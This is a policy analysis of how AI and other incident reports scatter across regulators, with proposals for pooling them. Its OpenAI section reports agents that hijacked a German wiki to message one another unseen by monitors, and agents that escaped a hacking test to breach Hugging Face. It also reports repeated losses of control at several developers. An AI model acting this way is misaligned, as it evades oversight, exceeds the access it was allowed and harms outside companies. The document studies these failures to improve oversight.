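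The overlap had some value. Ofcom concluded that it could not investigate images made in Grok's separate app because of how the law it enforces treats chatbots. The British data protection authority could investigate xAI as well as X. If only one regulator had been in charge, a gap in its powers could have left part of the problem uninvestigated.

The earlier warning, four months before the surge, is more troubling. In August 2025, journalists showed that xAI's image generator would produce nude pictures of celebrities, and American consumer groups recognised the signal and asked the authorities to investigate. The chain broke at the seventh step, because nobody with enough power acted on the warning in time.

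### OpenAI's agents in 2026

AI agents are programs that use a model and other software to carry out tasks with little human direction. In the spring of 2026, agents run by OpenAI took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. They wrote roughly 18,000 posts over two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers found the posts, which OpenAI's monitoring had missed. The company confirmed the incident on 5 September, weeks after its leaders learned of it.

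In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and described the attacker as an autonomous agent, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own.

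The attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November. OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it. Hugging Face could see the attack, and OpenAI could see the agents' activity but had not noticed anything wrong. The two companies put the evidence together without help from any authority.

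The wiki came first, so it might have served as a warning. If someone had noticed the posts in April or May and told OpenAI, the company would have had a reason before July to check how well it isolated its tests, though nobody knows whether it would have found the right weakness. The complaint alleges that OpenAI also ignored or missed other signs in the weeks before the attack. Monitoring agents on this scale is hard. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that being able to detect misbehaviour in one run is different from raising an alarm across millions of runs.

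In both cases the process failed at the first step. No regulator had a report about the wiki in the spring, so none could have matched it with anything, even if every incident database had been merged.

OpenAI later told California's investigators of more than 80 occasions on which it had lost control of agents during testing, but it had made only 27 public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both figures count the same kind of event, about two-thirds of the incidents were unknown outside the company until it answered an official inquiry. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that when an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government website with health insurance statistics, the company waited a month and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI has apologised for how it handled that case.

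Other developers had similar failures. Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a security test, and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) notes that Anthropic reported comparable incidents. These failures may have a shared cause, such as similar training or similarly weak test environments, or they may only look alike. To find out, someone would have to compare the technical records of all three developers. A database of short reports might prompt that comparison but could not replace it.

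### Whether OpenAI had to tell American states

Three American states have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to report serious failures. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. According to Fischer and Presta, developers must report within 15 days in California, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and within 72 hours in the other two states.

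All three laws require reports of a "critical safety incident" and, as Arnold and Llerena explain, define the term identically. The definition has four categories, and the first mentions a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model and that a developer sets through training.

| What the developer must report | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results | Nobody was hurt |
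| A catastrophic risk comes true, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The damage was far smaller |
| The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model uses deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

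Arnold and Llerena examine each condition of the fourth category. The agents may have deceived OpenAI by getting around its restrictions to obtain the test answers, or they may just have used every means available without trying to hide it. The public accounts did not establish which. The test was arguably not designed to provoke this behaviour, because OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill in a closed environment and had not planned an attack on a real company. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of the mass casualties the law addresses.

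They conclude that the breach was arguably not reportable under any of the three laws. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Californian officials agreed that the breach did not meet the reporting threshold in California's SB 53. New York and Illinois copied the definition, so a similar breach in 2027 would presumably raise the same doubts there. In August, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company itself wanted California to strengthen its law.

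The definition is somewhat circular, as Arnold and Llerena observe. Officials need details to judge whether a model deceived its developer or showed an increased risk, but they may not get those details unless the developer has already decided that it did. The third category covers even a complete loss of control only if someone is hurt, so it excludes what happened at Hugging Face, which it otherwise describes quite well.

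Even a compulsory report might not have taught anyone much, because the state laws require little more than the date and a short summary. That would not show how the agents escaped or whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before. Some of the laws also limit what a state may share from companies' assessments of the models they use internally. From 2027, three state offices could each hold part of the information about an incident and be unable to share some of it with each other or with the federal government. Scattering would then matter, but only for incidents that met the reporting definition.

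### Whether OpenAI had to tell the EU

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch argue that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act, but Küsters argues that it probably falls outside the reporting rules.

Commentators disagree on two legal questions. One is whether the harm was serious enough to count as a serious incident under the Act. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition arguably leaves out the breach, in which the agents reached five customer datasets, according to Hugging Face. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding.

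It is also unclear whether the Act applies to tests at all. Küsters relies on Article 2(8), which exempts testing before a product reaches the market. The Next Web adds that the duties in Article 55 begin once a developer has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI says that the model chiefly responsible was an internal one that it never released. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, so this argument may not cover the whole event. Article 2(8) also does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers could argue that an attack on a live company counts as such testing, or that it does not because OpenAI never intended to test anything there.

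Bastians and Herbosch have the stronger argument if the Commission's guidelines are right about cybersecurity and if the exemption ends when an experiment reaches an outsider's computers. Neither point is settled, and a court may have to decide both.

OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach anyway. It also filed a report about the wiki, where nobody has shown measurable harm, but the Commission has declined to say when it received that report. OpenAI did not file a formal report about a later incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, although the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The number of formal reports therefore depends as much on how OpenAI read the law as on how its agents behaved.

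Only one official recipient, in Brussels, was told of the breach at Hugging Face, which fell below California's reporting threshold. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, finds that people learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies that agents had broken into. It also notes that the EU's rules do not require an outside investigation or oblige developers to share lessons routinely with one another. The chain can therefore break at the eighth step even when a developer reports promptly and in full.

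### The inquiries as of December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the Commission documents. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the cases the first test of the Act's enforcement.

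In November the Commission asked for further details. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

By 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. A spokesperson said it had only requested information and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If so, the Commission could act even if OpenAI had no duty to report them.

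California has gone further. Its attorney general announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The suit rests on the state's general law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, an old legal claim against conduct that endangers the community, so it does not depend on the narrow definition in SB 53. The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, take away any profits from the alleged violations and impose civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation.

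Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The company points to the technical and independent reports it has published since the breach. No court has tested the state's allegations.

Other American officials are collecting their own evidence. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, sent OpenAI a letter in early August telling it to keep everything related to the breach. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has reportedly begun looking into OpenAI and other developers too.

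At this stage of the case, the harm from scattering is visible. In November the European Commission was asking how many incidents had occurred, while California already had a figure of more than 80 for OpenAI. If the authorities exchanged the company's answers, they could check whether the numbers agree, much as the DMV learned what Cruise had left out. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements. It is unclear whether the provision could cover a single American state.

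Authorities cannot share information that none of them has received. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoena with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The lawsuit may reduce what the company discloses for a while, because a company that faces penalties for each violation has good reason to describe as few as it can. Denmark's airlines reacted similarly when their reports became public. But a court can order a company to hand over documents, which a voluntary reporting scheme cannot do.

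### How far four cases can be trusted

These cases show how information about a failure can be lost, but not how often this happens. The manufacturer of the Therac-25 held several reports of the same danger while each hospital believed it was the only one affected. In the Cruise case, three authorities all received a version of events with the central fact missing. People investigated both cases because something had gone badly wrong. If a manufacturer linked two early reports and quietly corrected its software, there would be no scandal and probably no case to read.

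The selection also works in the other direction, because it leaves out faults that scattering hid completely. If a hospital, a bank and a recruiter each reported the model that drops the word "not" to a different authority, and the three authorities never compared the reports, nobody would know that there was a case to write about. None of the four cases involves a hidden fault that different sectors reported separately, but this is only weak evidence that such faults are rare. To measure how common they are, someone would have to start from known faults and look for the reports, as the American inspectors did with injured hospital patients.

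The connections between these cases are easier to see in hindsight. The staff in Yakima had one patient with a strange red mark and a letter in which the manufacturer ruled out its machine as the cause. The burn looks like an obvious warning to anyone who knows about the later deaths in Tyler.

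## Proposals for joining reports up and the evidence for them

Information stopped being passed on at different steps in the Therac-25, Cruise, Grok and OpenAI cases, so no single reform would have worked in every case. Governments and researchers have proposed four main ways to join reports up.

| Design | How a report would move | Steps it could repair | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single entry point | A company files once, and a portal sends each authority its part | Reporting | Whether anyone compares the reports |
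| Shared format | Each authority keeps its own reports but records the same fields | Recording and linking | Whether authorities exchange the reports, and whether people fill in the fields |
| Central analysis body | Companies, their staff and the public report through several channels, and one team reads the results | Linking and recognising a signal | Whether the team can make anyone act |
| Confidential reporting and independent investigation | Staff report to a body that cannot punish them, and investigators publish what went wrong | Reporting and telling others at risk | Who holds the company to account |

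Almost all the evidence for these designs comes from other industries, and much of it is the opinion of people who run or use the systems.

### A single entry point for the EU

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports, a portal run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data and cybersecurity law. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, is a separate law. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a company would submit one notification, and the portal would pass the relevant parts to each authority. The portal would cover reports required under NIS2, the GDPR, DORA, the Cyber Resilience Act and two laws on critical services and electronic identification. A hospital that lost patient records in a cyberattack could file one form for both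 the network-security authority and the data protection authority.

The hospital would still have to work out which laws applied and meet the earliest deadline, because the plan leaves most deadlines and thresholds as they are. The main exception is the GDPR. Organisations would have 96 hours instead of 72 to report a data breach, and would have to report only breaches likely to put people at high risk. Data protection authorities would therefore receive fewer reports. That may be sensible for their ordinary work, but it would make patterns harder to spot, as scattering reports already does.

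Nobody has measured whether such a portal leads companies to report more. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* repeats an estimate that the package will save at least €1 billion a year, but that forecast covers the whole package, including the rules on cookies. On a smaller scale, Luxembourg's regulator ILR runs an open-source platform that can take reports for several authorities under several laws, according to governments' comments in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The comments do not mention any pattern that the platform helped someone find.

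### Why governments rejected the EU portal

France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden set out their objections in March 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). Their most serious concern was that an attacker who broke into a portal holding reports from 27 countries would learn where companies and public bodies were weak. They also argued that reporting is a national responsibility, and that companies trust the national response teams that help them during an attack. Most companies operate in only one or a few countries, so they would gain little from a European portal.

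CENTR (2026), the association of registries that run national internet domains such as .de and .fr, made similar points. It added that a simple configuration error could disable reporting across the EU. Most European companies already report to the authorities of the country where they are established, so CENTR expected an EU portal to benefit mainly companies from outside the EU. It preferred one entry point per country.

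The Commission had already replied to some of this in February. Its presentation, circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes the portal as merely a "tool/conduit" and says it could connect to national platforms and work without storing data centrally. The Commission estimated that ENISA would need €6 million to build it and eight staff to maintain it. A national platform for two or three laws would cost between €150,000 and €1.5 million, or more if it was complex. For 27 countries, that is roughly €4 million to €40 million, so the European portal is not obviously the cheaper option.

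The governments were not persuaded, and by June more than a dozen supported a compromise in which ENISA would run only an information point and countries could set up their own entry points, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. The Council of the EU's note on the draft, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), says that ENISA would write open-source software for any country that wanted it, and that each country would keep control of what information it shared across borders and who could see it.

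The Council, which represents the governments, adopted its position on 21 October 2026. It calls for a national entry point in each member state, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The European Parliament seemed in July to favour the original EU portal, but it has not agreed a position, and talks with the Council cannot start until it does. A split in the largest political group had halted the Parliament's negotiations, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an early December report by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. Even if the Commission's version became law in mid-2027, the portal would open at the end of 2028 or later under the Commission's timetable of 18 to 24 months.

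### Whether the plan includes AI Act reports

The Commission's plan did not include AI Act reports. ILR, which also supervises AI products in Luxembourg, pointed this out in March and asked for the Act to be added. Cost can hardly be the main obstacle, since the Commission put the price of adding another law at €500,000.

The Council's later texts do not clearly change this. The title of the Council of the EU's June draft, *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (2026), lists the AI Act among the laws to be amended, but the amendment may not concern incident reports. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes the October position on incident reporting without mentioning the AI Act. So AI Act reports most likely remain outside the plan, though the Parliament could still add them.

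DIGITALEUROPE, the trade association for technology companies, wants the plan to go further. Its paper *Digital omnibus* (2026) asks for a portal that includes the AI Act, one core template for every law, a common threshold for reporting, and a shared 72-hour deadline across the cybersecurity laws. It argues that engineers who must write a report within 24 hours have less time to stop the attack, and that early reports are too incomplete for authorities to use. This argument reflects the experience of people who file such reports, but they also have an interest in filing fewer.

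The common template would make reports easier to compare, but the common threshold could make AI failures harder to compare because many might go unreported. DIGITALEUROPE wants to base the threshold on the NIS2 definition of a significant incident, which requires severe disruption of operations or substantial damage. A model that drops the word "not" from one hospital letter doesn't disrupt operations, and the damage may not look substantial until someone has seen many such letters.

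The Commission's president has since promised something broader. In October she told her party that companies would report data "only once" and that AI would help authorities use it, but she gave no details or dates (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen wants AI to cut how often EU businesses*).

### Why one place to file is not one place to analyse

Suppose the portal opens and covers the AI Act. A hospital supplier, a bank and a recruitment firm each use it to report that an AI system dropped the word "not". The portal sends the first report to the medical-device authority, the second to the financial supervisor and the third to the authority for high-risk AI. Nobody has read all three reports, even though they were submitted through the same website.

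The Commission's answer to the security objection makes this worse, because an analyst would have no collection to search if the portal stored nothing. Luxembourg's financial supervisor understood that ENISA would see only data identifying the companies, and asked how European financial authorities would get the reports if the database stayed in Luxembourg. The Council's version would have up to 27 collections, each under national control.

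The portal could instead keep a small index with the model's name and version, the type of failure and the date, and forward the rest of each report to the relevant authority. An analyst who saw the same model in entries from three authorities could ask each of them for details. A thief would learn much less from the index than from full reports, but it would still need protection because it would list known faults. The index would work only if the reports named the model.

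### A shared format with separate authorities

The OECD offers a format that authorities could adopt while keeping their own databases. *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) sets out 29 criteria on matters such as the event, the harm, the people affected, the data and the model. Only seven are mandatory, so a patient or a small firm can file a report, but most of the technical detail is optional. A report can therefore be complete under the framework without identifying the model inside the product or its version.

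Making the model's name compulsory would not be enough either. The hospital in the example does not know which model its software uses, so it would have to guess or write "unknown". Different people hold the necessary facts:

| What an analyst needs | Who is likely to know |
|---|---|
| The product's name and the exact time of the failure | The hospital |
| The model inside the product | The product's vendor |
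| The model's version at that time | The model's developer, from its logs |
| The type of failure, recorded separately from the harm | Someone who has compared the summary with the original document |

A good form would ask the hospital only for the first and last of these, and the authority would get the rest from the vendor and the developer. This would take more work than a form alone, and a law would have to require the companies to answer.

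Drug regulators' common forms and dictionaries are the best-known precedent, but software security has one that is closer to the AI problem. Since 1999, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme has given each publicly known security flaw a number. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, free software that programmers had built into a huge range of products. By using the number CVE-2021-44228, companies and governments in many countries could warn each other and know they meant the same flaw, whatever product it was in. More than 400 organisations can now assign the numbers, so the system does not depend on one office reading every report.

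AI faults could be numbered as software flaws are, but two authorities might not know whether they were looking at the same fault. Anyone with a copy of Log4j could test for its flaw and get the same result each time, whereas a model may drop a "not" from one letter in a thousand. Users also need to know which products contain the faulty part. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to keep a list of the main software components in their products. It is unclear whether the list would have to include a language model that a product reaches over the internet.

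Specialists may object that a common form leaves out details they need, such as how much money was lost (for a bank supervisor) or what happened to the patient (for a hospital inspector). The usual answer is a common set of questions with extra ones for each sector, which DIGITALEUROPE also proposes for cybersecurity. A harder problem is that the OECD framework is voluntary, and an authority that adopts it does not have to send its reports to anyone.

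### A central analysis body and several channels

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), by Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes a broader system for the United States. Organisations would have to report certain incidents and could report others voluntarily, and members of the public could report what happened to them. Sector agencies would run these three channels to a common standard so that the data could be combined, and an independent agency would investigate incidents.

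Each channel is meant to supply information the others lack. An applicant might suspect harm from a hiring tool that the company may not know about, and an engineer can see logs that the applicant cannot. The evidence on public reports is mixed. Consumers file most of the reports in the American drug database, but car owners' complaints covered very few of the crashes in NHTSA's Autopilot investigation. Public reports are likely to work best when the victim can see both the harm and the product that caused it, and a rejected job applicant often sees neither.

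Wei and Heim do not recommend one system for every purpose. They break the design into seven choices, such as who receives reports, whether near misses count, whether reporting is compulsory and whether reporters are anonymous, and they examine nine systems in safety-critical industries. Matched to the three purposes of incident reporting, the choices look roughly like this:

| Purpose | Recipient | Duty to report | Reporter's identity |
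|---|---|---|---|
| Learning, especially from near misses | A body that does not regulate the reporter | Mostly voluntary | Confidential |
| Accountability | A regulator | Compulsory above a clear threshold | Known |
| Quick response | Whoever can stop the harm | Compulsory, with a short deadline | Known |

A government that wants all three probably needs more than one channel. It can still have one team of analysts, as long as the team cannot pass a confidential reporter's name to the regulator. The table is a matter of judgement, because the nine systems differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which choice caused which result.

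A central body could also receive reports and do little with them. In 1998 Sam Boyden, a researcher at the American insurer State Farm, told NHTSA that he had found 21 cases in which the tread had come off Firestone tyres. NHTSA, the only national regulator for vehicle safety, did not open an investigation until May 2000, after a Houston television station had reported on the tyres. It eventually received reports of 271 deaths. Boyden noticed the pattern because a large insurer collects claims about every make of car and tyre, which is an argument for pooling reports, but NHTSA's response shows that a central body can still overlook the evidence it receives.

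Supporters of a central body can reply that the law creating it should specify what it must do with reports. After the Firestone tire failures, Congress required manufacturers to send NHTSA regular data on claims, complaints and warranty repairs, so that its staff would have more than scattered letters to work with. The law could similarly require an AI body to compare reports by model every month and publish its findings. The body would need engineers who could test suspected faults, and they are expensive to hire.

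### Confidential reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood the controller's clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made almost the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. They reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's pilots.

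The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, took over collecting the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A report moves through it in this way:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or member of the cabin crew describes what happened. The person's name and contact details are on a separate strip.
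2. NASA's analysts read the report and may telephone the reporter with questions.
3. NASA stamps the strip and sends it back as proof that the person reported.
4. The analysts remove details that could identify the people involved and add the report to a public database. If the danger is urgent, they alert the FAA or others who can deal with it.

The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone. If it learns of the same mistake in another way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot reported the mistake within ten days, the mistake was unintentional, and the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. Reports of accidents and crimes are not protected, and NASA passes them on with the names attached.

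The system's more than two million reports show that people are willing to use it, but not how many crashes it has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international group of aviation safety specialists, gives more direct evidence from Denmark. The country's air traffic control company received 980 reports in the year after a 2001 law on confidential reporting took effect, up from 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft coming too close to each other rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, so most of the additional reports concerned less serious events.

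That is a very large effect, but it comes from one company in one country, and the law introduced the duty to report and the protection at the same time. The American railway scheme copied NASA's but attracted few companies, so confidentiality alone may not bring in reports.

### Independent investigation and the AI Act

Aviation also keeps crash investigation separate from punishment. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes but cannot fine anyone. Courts cannot admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

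The board has already investigated at least one AI failure in detail. In March 2018, an automated test car belonging to Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. The software was not designed to expect pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The board published these findings, so Uber's competitors could check their own cars for the same weakness. Investigations like this can pass lessons from one company to others, but the board can investigate only a small number of such failures.

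Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the authority that receives a provider's report also enforces the Act, so the provider's lawyer has good reason to keep the report short and to argue that the AI did not cause the harm. Since August 2026 the Act has protected whistleblowers who report infringements, but an engineer who reports a near miss that broke no rule does not clearly qualify.

The EU already limits punishment for reported mistakes in aviation. Under a 2014 regulation, member states may not normally bring proceedings over an unintentional breach that they learned of only because someone reported it, and employers may not punish staff for reporting. Both protections have exceptions for deliberate wrongdoing and very serious negligence. A similar rule in the AI Act would protect a hospital technician who reported that she had trusted a faulty AI summary, and perhaps the engineer who released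 the model.

Critics can fairly object that this would let companies escape responsibility by confessing. Aviation schemes mainly protect individuals, who may have made one mistake under pressure, while the AI Act regulates companies that profit from the product. A scheme for AI could meet this objection by protecting the report but not the conduct it describes. An authority could still fine the company using logs, witnesses or a victim's complaint. Reports of deaths and serious injuries could stay outside the scheme, as accidents do at NASA. Article 73 would then continue to cover serious incidents, and the confidential channel would collect the near misses that no authority receives now.

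Anonymity is harder to provide in AI than in aviation. Hundreds of thousands of people work as pilots, controllers and mechanics in the United States, so removing a name and a flight number usually hides the reporter. Only a handful of companies develop the most powerful AI models, so a report that hundreds of agents had broken out of a test and used a public website to exchange messages would reveal its source even with every name removed. Confidential reporting would probably work better for hospitals, banks and other users of AI, because there are many more of them.

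### What harmonising American cyber rules has achieved

The United States has tried longer than most countries to combine overlapping reporting rules. In *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government* (2023), the Department of Homeland Security counted 52 federal requirements for reporting cyber incidents, 45 in force and seven proposed. It recommended a common definition of a reportable incident, common deadlines and a model form, and asked agencies to consider a shared portal.

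A law Congress passed in 2022 would join up reports of cyber incidents by sending them to one agency. Companies in critical sectors must report serious incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours. A company can avoid a second report if it has given another agency substantially the same information and that agency has an agreement with CISA. Any federal agency that receives a report must pass it to CISA within 24 hours. CISA must analyse the reports and publish its findings every quarter. Regulators may not punish a company on the basis of its report to CISA.

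In principle, this answers many of the objections to a portal, because the law requires someone to read the reports and gives companies a reason to write them honestly. But progress has been slow, because most of the duties depend on detailed rules. CISA proposed these in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version and postponed it to May 2026. There has not been time to measure whether companies file fewer duplicates or whether CISA finds more patterns. The Department of Homeland Security measured the size of the problem, but its recommendations are still expert opinion.

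Reporting has been standardised faster within single sectors. Since January 2025, DORA has given financial firms across the EU one set of reporting forms, and in April 2025 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, published a common format that supervisors elsewhere can adopt. Financial supervisors already agreed on what counted as a serious failure at a bank, whereas hospital inspectors and bank supervisors would first have to agree on what counts as a serious failure across both sectors.

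### The case for keeping authorities apart

Staff at a sector authority have the expertise to understand what a failure means. A medical-device inspector can see why a missing "not" in front of "allergic to penicillin" is dangerous, and a bank supervisor can tell whether a false loan default is a clerical error or a sign of weak controls. Staff in a central AI office would have to ask them. NHTSA's crash form is good evidence for specialised reporting, because a form written for every industry could not collect such precise detail about what a car's automation was doing.

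Separate authorities can also make up for each other's gaps in knowledge or powers, as they did with Cruise and Grok.

The argument from trust is weaker for AI than for cybersecurity. The six governments say that companies confide in national response teams partly because the teams help them during an attack, and CENTR describes similar long-standing ties. Neither gives figures, and the governments were defending their own authorities. A company whose model has dropped a word has no emergency that an AI authority could help with, so it has less to gain from contacting one.

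Separate authorities can still pool their reports. Under the EU's aviation regulation, national authorities receive and investigate reports in their own countries, then send them to a European Central Repository. A network of analysts from the member states and the EU's aviation safety agency studies them together. This sharing is easier in aviation than it would be for AI, because everyone in the network works on the same kind of machine and records its make and model.
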